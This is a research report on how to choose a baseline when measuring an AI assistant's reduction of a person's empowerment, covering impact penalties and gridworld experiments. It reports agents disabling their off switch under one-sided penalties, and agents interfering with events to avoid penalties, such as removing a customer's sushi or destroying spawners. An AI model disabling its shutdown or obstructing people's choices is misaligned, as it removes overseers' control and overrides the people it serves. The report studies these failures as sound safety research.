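# Choosing the baseline against which loss of human empowerment is measured

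## Empowerment, its loss, and why a reference point is needed

In research on artificial agents, *empowerment* is the amount of influence, measured in bits, that an agent's actions can have on the future states of its world. The agent may be a robot, a simulated creature or a person. Computer scientists introduced the measure in 2005 to describe animals and robots acting on their own behalf. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017) proposed it as a general guide for how robots should behave around people. Later work on AI assistants mostly treated it as a quantity for the assistant to increase.

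A more modest rule would only forbid an assistant (here, any AI system whose effect on a person's empowerment is in question) from reducing that empowerment. This rule is incomplete because it doesn't specify what the person's current empowerment should be compared with. The comparison could be with her situation before the assistant arrived, the situation she would be in had the assistant stayed idle, or some other situation. The situation used for comparison, whether actual or hypothetical, is the *baseline*. Two people who agree on how to measure empowerment can still disagree about whether an assistant has reduced it if they use different baselines.

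### Counting influence in bits

Researchers usually model the world as moving through time steps. At each step, the world's *state* describes everything relevant to the problem, such as where the person is standing and which doors are open. The person and the assistant each choose an *action*. The state and the actions together determine the next state, or at least the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions given the state.

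Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treated the route from actions to later states as a communication channel, the kind of thing engineers study when they ask how much data a telephone line can carry. The agent "sends" by choosing a sequence of *n* actions and "receives" through its own sensor *n* steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$E_n = \max_{p(a)} I(A;\, S_{t+n})$$

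Here $A$ is the sequence of *n* actions starting at time *t*, $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading at the end, and $p(a)$ is the probability of choosing each sequence $a$. $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one quantity gives about the other. The maximum is over all possible choices of $p(a)$. Later work on assistance often assumes that the person sees the whole state, so the sensor reading is the state itself.

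The number of available actions does not determine empowerment by itself. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has zero bits of empowerment.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — an Introduction*, worked out the case that matters most for what follows. Mutual information equals $H(S) - H(S \mid A)$, where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity in bits. Suppose each action sequence leads to exactly one result. Then anyone who knows the actions also knows the result, so the second term is zero and only $H(S)$ remains. Entropy is largest when all the reachable results are equally likely. With *k* of them, each has probability $1/k$, and

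$$E = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}\log_2\frac{1}{k} = \log_2 k.$$

A person who can bring about any one of *k* distinguishable outcomes for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of empowerment. One outcome gives 0 bits, two give 1, and eight give 3. Because the scale is logarithmic, losing one bit always means losing half the outcomes. A limit on the loss in bits therefore limits the proportion of outcomes lost, rather than the number. For example, losing four rooms in a house of eight is a loss of one bit, while losing four rooms in a building of 64 is a loss of about 0.09 bits.

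An early demonstration resembles the case of a person whose way somebody has blocked. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv put an agent on an infinite square grid where it could step in four directions or stay put. In *n* steps it can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells, which gives 61 cells and about 5.93 bits for five steps. They then added a box, without building into the measure any judgement of whether boxes are good or bad. When the agent could not move the box, five-step empowerment near it fell to as little as 5.86 bits (roughly 58 cells), because the box closed off some paths. When the agent could push the box and perceive where it was, empowerment near it rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the box's possible positions now counted among the outcomes.

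Recent versions are more general. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, let the person react to what she sees along the way and score her whole path instead of its endpoint. In their deterministic examples, empowerment again reduces to a count, the $\log_2$ of the number of distinguishable paths. Their formula also holds the assistant's policy fixed, so the person's empowerment in a state depends on how the assistant will behave from that state on. A person in a house with every door open has little influence if the assistant will shut each door as she approaches. An assistant can therefore lower someone's empowerment through the state it leaves behind or what it is set to do next.

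Unlike measures that count influence over states, the one in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) is built from the goals a person could attain. It too equals $\log_2 k$ when she can attain any of *k* goals for sure.

### What a person could do and what she does

Because the definition takes a maximum, it scores the person as if she were free to use her actions in whatever way carries the most information, regardless of her habits and wishes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state that the maximising behaviour is a device for scoring the state, not a model of what the human will do.

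Much of the recent work on assistance drops the maximum. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants on what it calls *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the human's actions and future states under the policies that the human and the robot actually follow. The reason is partly practical. An assistant can collect samples of what this person does, whereas it has no samples of what she would do under some other, more powerful policy. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use a version with a fixed horizon of $H$ steps:

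$$E^H(s;\, \pi_A) = I(A_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s)$$

The actions $A$ are those of the person whose empowerment we are measuring, $\pi_A$ is the assistant's policy, and everyone else also follows a given policy.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) compares the original version, which it calls *potential empowerment*, with *effective empowerment*, and notes that researchers sometimes conflate the two. In the paper's example, a hiker at the peak of a mountain has potential empowerment because she can choose from many trails, and she shows effective empowerment when she actually walks down different trails on different occasions.

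Measured loss can differ greatly between potential and effective empowerment. Suppose a resident can reach eight rooms but goes to only two of them, equally often. Her potential empowerment is 3 bits and her effective empowerment is 1 bit. If somebody blocks four of the rooms she never enters, her potential empowerment drops to 2 bits, but her effective empowerment stays at 1 bit. If she always went to the same room, her effective empowerment would be zero even if every room were open.

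The confusion Ji and colleagues describe is easy to make. Yang and colleagues explain effective empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. They write that the agent with the key has more effective empowerment even if she chooses not to leave. That is true of potential empowerment, but on the formula above, a key she never uses adds nothing to her effective empowerment, because her policy never produces the actions the key makes possible.

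### Reduced compared with what?

If a resident has 2 bits of empowerment today, we can't determine from these formulas alone whether she has suffered a loss, or whether the assistant is to blame for it. Yang and colleagues therefore define disempowerment by comparing two assistant policies, the one under examination and a *reference policy*. They only ever claim that an assistant disempowers a bystander *relative to* some other assistant in the same environment. The same conduct could count as harmless if the reference policy were different.

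Researchers had faced this question some years earlier in work on side effects. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room will probably forget to mention the vase in its path, and no designer can list everything a robot ought to leave alone. One response is an *impact measure*, which scores how much the system has changed its surroundings. The designer subtracts that score from the system's reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed that such a penalty involves two separate choices, a baseline state and a measure of how far the current state deviates from it, and traced different kinds of bad behaviour to each choice.

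The same separation works for empowerment. Bits of influence supply the measure, and the baseline remains to be chosen.

The analogy has limits. Heitzig and Potham point out that the best-known impact measures count what the AI system can still reach or achieve and ignore what a human can. Yang and colleagues add that a state may remain reachable even though the person's own actions no longer decide whether it comes about, for instance because the assistant now controls the path to it. Both objections concern the choice of measure, but the problem of choosing a baseline is the same whether one counts vases, an agent's options or a person's options.

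Most candidate baselines refer to the assistant "doing nothing", and that phrase needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues assume that the system has a special action, the *no-op*, with the same effect as the system being off for that one time step. An *inaction policy* is the rule the assistant follows when it does nothing, usually a no-op at every step. With these terms the four main baselines are short to state:

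- The *starting-state baseline* is the situation at the moment when the assistant began.
- The *initial inaction baseline* is where things would stand now had the assistant done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is where things would stand now had the assistant done nothing in place of its last action, with everything before that action unchanged.
- The *no-AI baseline* is a world in which nobody ever deployed the assistant or switched it on.

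*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) distinguishes between an assistant that does nothing and one that was never there, because a system's mere presence can influence its environment. For example, people may behave differently around a system even before it does anything.

### Three tests for a baseline

A baseline is meant to separate what the assistant contributed from everything else that happened, not to describe how things ought to be. This separation can go wrong in several ways described in the literature on side effects, and three of them matter for human empowerment.

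One test is whether the comparison catches *delayed effects*, which appear some steps after the action that caused them. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks only when it reaches the end of the belt, so a comparison made right after the action shows no damage. By the time the vase breaks, the agent's latest action may have nothing to do with it. Losses of empowerment are often delayed in this way. If an assistant deletes a person's only backup, she won't notice the loss until her computer fails.

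Another test concerns *offsetting*, in which the assistant undoes its own effect to return the world to the baseline. In a second scene from Krakovna and colleagues, the vase is already on the belt and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. If the penalty depends on distance from a world where the vase broke, the agent has a reason to put the vase back after collecting its reward. Similarly, an assistant might give a person a new option and later withdraw it, which would reduce its measured impact.

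Some offsetting is desirable, however. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, where wind through the open door could knock over a vase inside. Closing the door on the way out is also offsetting. They consider it desirable to undo something that was only a means to the task's purpose (the open door), but not to undo the result that made the task worth doing (the unbroken vase). The test is therefore that a baseline should not reward *harmful* offsetting. A comparison that removed every motive to offset would pass this test, but it would also leave the robot with no reason to shut the door.

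The remaining test is whether the comparison leaves out changes that the person would have made anyway. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it. This change is irreversible, but the agent didn't cause it. If the agent's penalty still increases, the agent has a motive to take the dish off the belt. Doing so would be *interference*, which means keeping the measured loss low by preventing changes that nature or other people would have brought about.

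Interference seems a more serious worry for empowerment than for vases. People often give up options for good reasons, as when they sell a car, sign a lease or turn down a job. An assistant held responsible for each of these losses would have a reason to obstruct a person's decisions to preserve her ability to choose.

### A house with eight rooms

The following example was invented for this report to compare the baselines. A resident shares a house with an assistant. At step 0 she can reach eight rooms, so her empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If she can later reach only four, her empowerment falls to $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

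The count is the number of rooms she can reach *now*, with doors and boxes as they are, whether or not she ever wants to enter them. This makes it a very simple measure of potential empowerment. A measure with a long horizon might detect an obstruction several steps before it happens. The simple count cannot, so if a delayed effect is detected, that is due to the method of comparison.

In Case 1, the assistant stacks boxes in a corridor at step 1. The stack falls at step 3 and blocks four rooms.

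In Case 2, a door is going to jam at step 2 and cut off four rooms. The assistant wedges it open at step 1. The assistant could pull the wedge out at step 3, and the door would jam at once.

In Case 3, the resident closes four rooms for good at step 2, perhaps because she is tired of heating them. She does this whatever the assistant does.

In case 4, the resident permanently closes four rooms at step 2 because the assistant advised it at step 1. Without the advice, she would have kept all eight open.

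| Case | Rooms reachable at steps 0, 1, 2, 3 | The same, had the assistant done nothing throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1: falling boxes | 8, 8, 8, 4 | 8, 8, 8, 8 |
| 2: wedge stays in | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 4, 4 |
| 2: assistant pulls the wedge at step 3 | 8, 8, 8, 4 | 8, 8, 4, 4 |
| 3: resident's own decision | 8, 8, 4, 4 | 8, 8, 4, 4 |
| 4: resident follows advice | 8, 8, 4, 4 | 8, 8, 8, 8 |

The middle column shows what an observer in the house could count, and it is identical for cases 3 and 4. In both, the resident closes the doors herself and the assistant never touches them. The cases differ only in what she would have done if the assistant had said nothing, which the observer cannot see.

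## From a baseline to a penalty or a limit

A baseline gives a designer a situation to compare with the resident's own, but it doesn't by itself change how an assistant behaves. The designer still has to turn the difference between the two situations into a number and decide how that number should affect the assistant's choices.

Krakovna and colleagues put both parts into one formula. At each step the agent receives, in place of the bare task reward $r$,

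$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state its action led to, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state for the same moment. The *deviation measure* $d$ quantifies how far apart they are, and $\beta$ is a positive weight the designer picks.

One simple choice of $d$ is the difficulty of getting from the current state back to the baseline state. This $d$ reaches its maximum as soon as return is impossible, so an agent that has already broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Changing the baseline can't fix this, because the problem is in $d$.

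### Putting empowerment into the formula

Better deviation measures in the same paper share a general form, the *value-difference* form:

$$d(s;\, s') = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\big)$$

Each $x$ is a source of value, $V_x(s)$ is how much of that value is available in state $s$, $w_x$ is a weight, and $f$ turns each difference into a penalty.

In *relative reachability*, the sources of value are states. The reachability $R(s; x)$ is 1 if the agent is already at $x$, shrinks by a discount factor for each step that it needs to get there, and is 0 if it can't get there at all. Averaging the falls in reachability gives

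$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. *Attainable utility* uses a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions instead, each standing for a goal that the agent might have had. $V_r(s)$ is the most reward of kind $r$ that the agent could collect from $s$ if it pursued nothing else:

$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s') - V_r(s)\big|$$

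To measure loss of human empowerment, keep a single source of value, the person's empowerment $E$, and give it a weight of 1:

$$\text{loss} = \max\big(E(s') - E(s),\, 0\big)$$

In the falling-boxes case, the resident ends with four rooms but would have had eight if the assistant had done nothing, so her loss is $3 - 2 = 1$ bit.

### A price or a prohibition

A penalty subtracts $\beta$ units of reward from the assistant for each bit of lost empowerment. Suppose the assistant earns 4 more units by stacking the boxes in the corridor than by carrying them to the cellar. It carries them to the cellar if $\beta = 10$, but blocks the corridor if $\beta = 3$, for a net gain of one unit.

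A limit, unlike a penalty, rules out any action whose predicted loss exceeds some amount $c$, whatever the reward. Krakovna and colleagues prefer penalties because some tasks require irreversible actions. An agent told to make an omelette, for example, has to break eggs, so a constraint never to make the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette. A penalty can allow the agent to break the eggs while still discouraging it from breaking a vase that it could easily walk around.

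The same problem comes up with people. If the resident asks the assistant to brick up four draughty rooms, a limit of half a bit prevents it from helping her. Under a penalty, a large enough reward for following her instructions would outweigh the penalty, but so would a large enough reward for anything else. The omelette argument depends on the assumption that a high task reward means the loss is worth it to the person who bears it. This assumption fails when the assistant works for somebody else, because the reward then measures what the user gains, and the resident gets no share of it.

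A penalty and a limit are closer mathematically than they look. Lindner and colleagues point out that the penalty's weight can act as a Lagrange multiplier, so that the penalised problem has the same solution as one constrained by an implied limit. A designer could in principle set a limit by choosing a weight, but the limit that a weight implies depends on the task reward. If the reward doubles, the same weight implies a looser limit.

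Finding a good weight is also difficult. The weight has to convert bits into units of reward, and Lindner and colleagues report that the useful range can be very narrow. A designer who starts high and lowers the weight in fixed steps may jump straight from an assistant that does nothing to one that does damage. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) also had to tune a weight, though their bonus had no baseline. They rewarded a software copilot for increasing a player's empowerment in a moon-landing game, tried weights from 0.00001 to 10, and got the best results at 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

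Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, divides the attainable-utility penalty by the total value at stake, which makes the weight easier to interpret. In his small test worlds, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. This reduces all the other values to zero, so the net reward is $1 - \lambda$ for a weight of $\lambda$, and the agent never finishes the task if $\lambda$ is above 1. Dividing a person's loss in bits by $E(s')$ would do something similar. Someone who falls from two options to one would score 1, the maximum, while someone who falls from 1,024 to 512 would score 0.1, although each has lost one bit.

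The meaning of $\beta$ also depends on the baseline. If the comparison is with a world where the assistant never acted, the assistant is penalized for the blocked corridor at every step while the boxes lie there, so ten steps add up to a penalty of $10\beta$. The stepwise inaction baseline penalizes each action only once. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes a version that penalizes the discounted *change* in deviation at each step. The intermediate deviations cancel in the sum, so the total penalty depends only on how far the final state is from its baseline.

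A limit raises the same accounting issue. If the cap is 0.1 bits per action and the baseline resets before each action, ten permitted actions can halve what a person can do.

### Counting gains as well as losses

The loss formula is *one-sided*, so a rise above the baseline counts as zero. Relative reachability is also one-sided, but attainable utility uses the absolute difference and so penalises rises and falls alike. Turner penalises rises to deter an agent from disabling its off switch. If the agent's designers are about to switch it off, disabling the switch raises its ability to pursue every goal, because it could achieve nothing once switched off. A one-sided penalty doesn't deter this, and agents with one-sided penalties did disable the switch in gridworld tests by Turner and by Krakovna and colleagues.

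The argument changes when the abilities being measured are the resident's. If she holds the switch, disabling it takes an ability away from her. A one-sided loss can capture that, but only if the measure counts "assistant off" as an outcome, which a count of rooms does not. Suppose that with the assistant off, a door would jam and leave her four rooms, while with the switch disabled she keeps all eight. By the room count, disabling the switch is a gain of 1 bit. The absolute difference would penalize the assistant for that gain, but the penalty would be for keeping the rooms open, not for disabling the switch.

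Penalizing gains also discourages the assistant from helping. When the assistant wedges the door open, the resident has 3 bits instead of the 2 she would have had if it had done nothing. The one-sided loss is 0, but the absolute difference is 1 bit, which the assistant can remove by pulling out the wedge. Lindner and colleagues make the same complaint about impact measures in general. A system that found a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job would have a reason not to use it.

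Penalties on gains may not even achieve their purpose. Naiff and Goel report that an agent can escape a penalty on increases in its own abilities by building a second agent, whose abilities don't count as its own. Penalties on decreases don't have this loophole. A measure of the resident's empowerment is also less exposed to it, because she loses the same 1 bit if a second machine bars four of her rooms. Counting only losses therefore looks like the better starting point for a rule against disempowerment, with control over the assistant listed explicitly among the things the person can do.

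The result also depends on whether the designer discards gains at each step or only after adding up the whole run. Yang and colleagues add up a person's empowerment over a run, discounting later steps, and subtract the total under one assistant from the total under another. Gains at one time can therefore cancel losses at another. If an assistant gives the resident 16 rooms to go to for five steps and then four for the next five, her undiscounted total is $5 \times 4 + 5 \times 2 = 30$ bits, the same as with eight rooms throughout. If the designer instead applies the one-sided formula at each step, the last five steps each show a loss of 1 bit.

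### One option in exchange for another

Gains can also cancel losses within a single moment, and Krakovna and colleagues therefore object to penalising falls in empowerment at all. Empowerment can equal its baseline value even when one state that was reachable from the baseline no longer is and a different state has become reachable. In their example, an agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, which will break at the end of the belt. The agent's empowerment may not change, in which case it receives no penalty for destroying the vase.

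Their example concerns the agent's own empowerment, but the arithmetic is the same for a person. Suppose the assistant bars four of the resident's eight rooms and builds her four garden sheds. She can still reach eight places, so the loss is $\log_2 8 - \log_2 8 = 0$ bits, even if one of the barred rooms is her bedroom. With twelve sheds instead of four, her measured empowerment would rise by one bit.

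*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) states the objection more broadly, arguing that a loss in bits has no connection to any reward and so gives no information about what the person can still attain by her own standards.

The obvious reply is to compare options one by one and add up only the decreases, as relative reachability does, but to use the resident's ability to reach each place instead of the agent's. There are twelve places, eight rooms and four sheds. If each counts equally and distance doesn't matter, the four lost rooms give a loss of $4/12 \approx 0.33$, and the sheds can't reduce it. If distance does matter, the loss also includes inconvenience. At a discount of 0.9 per step, moving the kitchen from two steps away to ten lowers its reachability from 0.81 to about 0.35, even though the number of rooms stays the same.

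This repair can require a lot of computation. As Turner notes, relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states. A house with twelve places and ten doors, each open or shut, has $12 \times 2^{10} = 12{,}288$ states and about 151 million pairs. Krakovna and colleagues accept that their exact measure is impractical beyond gridworlds and suggest using a set of representative states. Attainable utility needs less computation, since the agent only has to learn one value function per goal, and in Turner's gridworlds five randomly generated goals were enough. But a handful of random goals might not include any that depend on a particular resident's bedroom.

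A more serious difficulty is that somebody must decide what counts as an option and how much weight to give it. With equal weights, a broom cupboard counts as much as a bedroom. Krakovna and colleagues propose learning the weights from human feedback, and Naiff and Goel argue that some such judgement is unavoidable. In their example, an AI notices that its actions will slightly shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. But much of the appeal of empowerment for assistance research was that nobody had to work out what the person wants, and choosing weights brings back part of that problem.

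The repair can also be too strict. If the assistant removes four sheds and opens four new rooms, the resident has probably gained, yet the option-by-option loss is again 0.33. A designer could instead weight the options, sum the gains and losses, and count any net gain as zero. With a weight of 3 for a room and 1 for a shed, losing four rooms and gaining four sheds is a net loss of 8, while the reverse trade counts as no loss. This method allows good exchanges but depends even more on the weights.

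*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* considers ranking situations by dominance alone, which needs no weights because a person counts as worse off only when she has lost options and gained none. It finds that many pairs of situations then can't be compared, which leaves no single number to penalise or cap. Rooms and sheds would be such a pair, since neither list of places contains the other.

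Moving from states to goals doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Heitzig and Potham compute a discounted probability that the person attains each possible goal, then combine these probabilities into one figure. They require that the figure not depend on which goal has which probability, so it stays the same if two goals swap probabilities. A designer could detect the swap by comparing each goal's probability with its baseline value before combining the probabilities.

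### What the assistant will do next

The formulas above leave out the assistant's later behaviour, on which the resident's empowerment also depends. Suppose four of the resident's rooms are upstairs and she can't climb the stairs without help. She has 3 bits if the assistant will go on helping her and 2 bits if it goes inert, with every door and chair in the same place. The loss formula therefore needs a policy on each side:

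$$\text{loss} = \max\big(E(s';\, \pi') - E(s;\, \pi),\, 0\big)$$

Here $\pi'$ is what the assistant does from the baseline state on, and $\pi$ is what it does from the actual state on. Two possible actions show how much the choice matters. The assistant could hang up a coat, which affects nobody's movements, or it could bar the four upstairs rooms.

| Assumed after the baseline state | Assumed after the actual state | Loss from hanging up the coat | Loss from barring the rooms |
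|---|---|---|---|
| keeps helping | keeps helping | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| inert | inert | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| keeps helping | inert | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| inert | keeps helping | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Only the top row distinguishes the two actions. When both sides assume an inert assistant, barring the rooms counts as no loss, because the resident couldn't have gone upstairs anyway. The mixed rows add or subtract the value of the help itself, so a coat counts as a 1-bit loss or four barred rooms count as no loss.

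Yet the top row gives the wrong result if the assistant bars nothing but stops helping. The resident loses four rooms, but a calculation that assumes continued help gives 0. To catch this loss, $\pi$ has to be the policy the assistant will actually follow, which gives $3 - 2 = 1$ bit. Yang and colleagues' comparison of two assistant policies works this way. But the penalty then depends on the policy it is supposed to shape, so training has to keep recomputing it as the assistant learns.

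Impact measures often make the simpler assumption that the assistant takes its action and then never acts again. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that assumes this can jump but can't plan its landing. Similarly, an assistant halfway through helping someone upstairs would be scored as if it were about to strand her there.

Du and colleagues write human empowerment as a function of the human's state alone, which can miss the effect of the assistant's later behaviour. In their moon-landing game, the copilot's bonus came from simulating ten random flights from each state and measuring how widely the end points spread. A steady hover may score well because the craft could go many ways from there. But if the copilot will override the player's attempts to land, the player can't use those possibilities.

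Impact measures that track the agent's own abilities, which Naiff and Goel call *indexical*, mostly avoid this difficulty. To work out what it could achieve for a given goal, the agent assumes it will pursue that goal as well as possible, and this determines its later behaviour. But in a measure of the resident's abilities, the assistant is part of her environment, so assuming that she pursues her goal as well as possible doesn't determine what the assistant will do.

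Turner looked at the agent's side because an agent that can still pursue many arbitrary goals can probably still pursue the right one after its designers correct it. Preserving the agent's options protects people only indirectly. If the assistant locks four of the eight rooms and keeps the key, its own reachability hardly changes, because it can still enter all eight. But the resident's empowerment falls from 3 bits to 2 unless the assistant will unlock the doors whenever she asks.

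## The starting state as baseline

The simplest candidate compares the person's empowerment now with her empowerment when the assistant began. The baseline state in the loss formula is then the starting state $s_0$ at every step:

$$\text{loss}_t = \max\big(E(s_0) - E(s_t),\, 0\big)$$

The resident's baseline, $E(s_0)$, stays at 3 bits throughout. Under a penalty, the assistant is penalized for any shortfall again at every step until her empowerment returns to that level.

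| What happens | Rooms at steps 0, 1, 2, 3 | Loss in bits at steps 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the boxes fall | 8, 8, 8, 4 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Case 2: the assistant never touches the door | 8, 8, 4, 4 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Case 2: the wedge stays in | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Case 2: the assistant pulls the wedge at step 3 | 8, 8, 8, 4 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Case 3: the resident's own decision | 8, 8, 4, 4 | 0, 1, 1 |
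| Case 4: the resident follows advice | 8, 8, 4, 4 | 0, 1, 1 |

Computing these losses requires only two counts of rooms, without a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) chose a starting-state penalty for their agents in *SafeLife 1.0* partly for this reason, since it meant they did not have to give each agent a full simulation of its environment.

A delayed loss counts when it occurs. The boxes fall two steps after the assistant stacks them, so the assistant receives the penalty at step 3, even if it is doing something harmless by then. If it is trained on its total reward over the whole run, it can learn that stacking boxes leads to the penalty. A limit requires a forecast, because the resident still has eight rooms right after the assistant stacks the boxes.

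The assistant also gains nothing by returning the house to a worse default. Pulling out the wedge incurs a 1-bit penalty, even though the resident would have had four rooms without the assistant's help. In the conveyor-belt test with the vase, Krakovna and colleagues found that every penalty with this baseline performed well. The vase was intact at the start, so putting it back on the belt to be smashed would have moved the world away from the baseline.

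*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) points out that each baseline relies on an assumption about how the world came to suit people's goals. Using the starting state means assuming that somebody had already arranged things well when the agent started. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to believe this. People have usually been acting in a house before a robot arrives, so an unbroken vase in the middle of a room is evidence that they took care to walk around it.

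But the assumption can be wrong. If four of the resident's rooms were already jammed shut when the assistant arrived, her baseline stays at 2 bits. Suppose she later opens them herself, which raises her empowerment to 3 bits. The assistant could then bar any four rooms without penalty, because she would only be back at her baseline.

### Losses the assistant didn't cause

In case 3 the assistant receives a penalty of $2\beta$ for a decision it had no part in. It could avoid the penalty by keeping the resident away from the doors.

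*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives a formal test for this kind of incentive. The incentive exists if some policy does better than the default policy when the task reward is removed and only the penalty is left. In case 3, doing nothing scores $-2\beta$ and obstructing the resident scores 0, so the assistant has an incentive to interfere for every positive $\beta$. Tuning $\beta$ can only change how much of its task reward the assistant would give up to stop her.

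Case 2 has the same arithmetic. If the assistant never touches the door, it incurs a penalty of $2\beta$ because the door jammed by itself, while if it wedges the door open, it incurs none. Most people would welcome the wedge, but the formal test puts it in the same class as obstructing the resident, because in both cases the assistant departs from doing nothing in order to avoid the penalty. The starting-state baseline turns a rule against reducing her empowerment into a duty to prevent every loss, whoever or whatever causes it, which would include losses from a landlord's decision to sell or from her own ageing.

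A hard limit creates a different problem because it can forbid every action. Once the resident has closed four rooms, her loss is 1 bit whatever the assistant does next, so a limit of half a bit forbids even the no-op. The designer then has to add a rule for what the assistant does when nothing is allowed.

The incentive remains even if the measure also counts closing the four rooms as something she can bring about. Before she decides, she can end up in any of eight rooms with everything open, or in any of four with the rest closed. That makes 12 outcomes, or about 3.58 bits. After she closes the rooms, she has four outcomes left, a loss of 1.58 bits. If the assistant makes closing them impossible, she keeps eight outcomes and loses only 0.58 bits, so obstructing her still counts as a smaller loss than letting her close them.

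### The sushi test

Krakovna and colleagues built a small gridworld version of their sushi restaurant example to test whether agents would interfere. The belt moves the customer's dish one square after each of the agent's actions. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. It can get there by walking through the square with the sushi, which knocks the dish off the belt, or by going left and then down, which leaves the dish alone. Both routes take the same number of steps.

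The researchers scored the agents from 0 (the dish comes off the belt) to 1 (it doesn't), averaging over 20 runs. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to prefer either route and mostly left the dish alone. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state, and close to 1 when it was either form of inaction.

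The team tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best weight for each penalty. Tuning the weight couldn't have helped the starting-state agents, because when two routes are equally long, even a tiny penalty decides between them. For the same reason, the experiment establishes the direction of the incentive but not its strength, so we don't know how long a detour an agent would make to get at the sushi.

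An agent penalized with the *unreachability* measure did leave the sushi alone, even with the starting state as baseline. This measure, the simple $d$ that has the same value for one broken vase as for a hundred, was at its maximum of 1 on both routes because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did. The penalty therefore had no influence on the agent's choice. In another gridworld, the same insensitivity led the agent to push a box into a corner, where it was stuck, because pushing it to the side took longer and brought the same maximum penalty. Empowerment loss is graded, like relative reachability, so it would not avoid the sushi problem in this way.

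Agents behaved similarly in other experiments. In a gridworld where a pallet is moving towards a person, Turner and colleagues found that an agent using a starting-state version of attainable utility blocked the pallet, while agents using versions with inaction baselines let it through. Shah and colleagues tested a robot that was penalised for any departure from the initial features of a room containing a toy train. It immediately broke the train, which kept the train's location the same.

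Wainwright and Eckersley used larger worlds built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. Some levels contain "spawners" that keep producing new live cells at random. The agents received a penalty for each cell that differed from its starting value, and in an otherwise empty region of spawners they would destroy the spawners rather than let new patterns grow.

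The train and spawner experiments are weaker evidence about empowerment than the sushi experiment. A count of the resident's rooms doesn't change when a toy train moves, so an assistant that protects her empowerment has no reason to stop it. Eating sushi is closer to the choices in this report, because the customer uses up an option by taking it. None of these experiments measured a person's empowerment, and the argument against this baseline as a rule for assistants depends as much on the arithmetic in case 3 as on the gridworlds. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) rejects the starting state because it may penalise changes the agent didn't cause.

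### Comparing with the current state

The baseline also depends on when the assistant "began". If its operator restarts it every night and resets the comparison, yesterday's loss becomes part of today's baseline. Resetting at every step gives a variant that compares the person's empowerment after each step with her empowerment just before it:

$$\text{loss}_t = \max\big(E(s_{t-1}) - E(s_t),\, 0\big)$$

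In each case with a loss, the assistant is now penalized for 1 bit at the step when the rooms close and for nothing afterwards. The penalty in case 3 is $\beta$ instead of $2\beta$, so the assistant still does better by stopping the resident. The variant does protect what she gains along the way. If she clears four jammed rooms herself, they enter the baseline at the next step, and the assistant is penalized if it then bars them.

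Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, build their definition of an agency-preserving action on this comparison. They argue that an AI system can do everything people intend and still wear away their future options. Each goal $g_i$ open to a person at time $t$ has a value $f(g_{i,t})$, which reflects both its usefulness and her capacity to achieve it. They score an action $a$ by

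$$K'(F_t, a) = \sum_i U_i(a)\, f(g_{i,t+1})$$

where $F_t$ is the total value of her goals before the action. The factor $U_i(a)$ is 1 if goal $i$ is worth at least as much after the action as before it, and a penalty factor $\zeta_i$ otherwise. The factor is there so that a large gain on one goal can't justify the complete loss of another.

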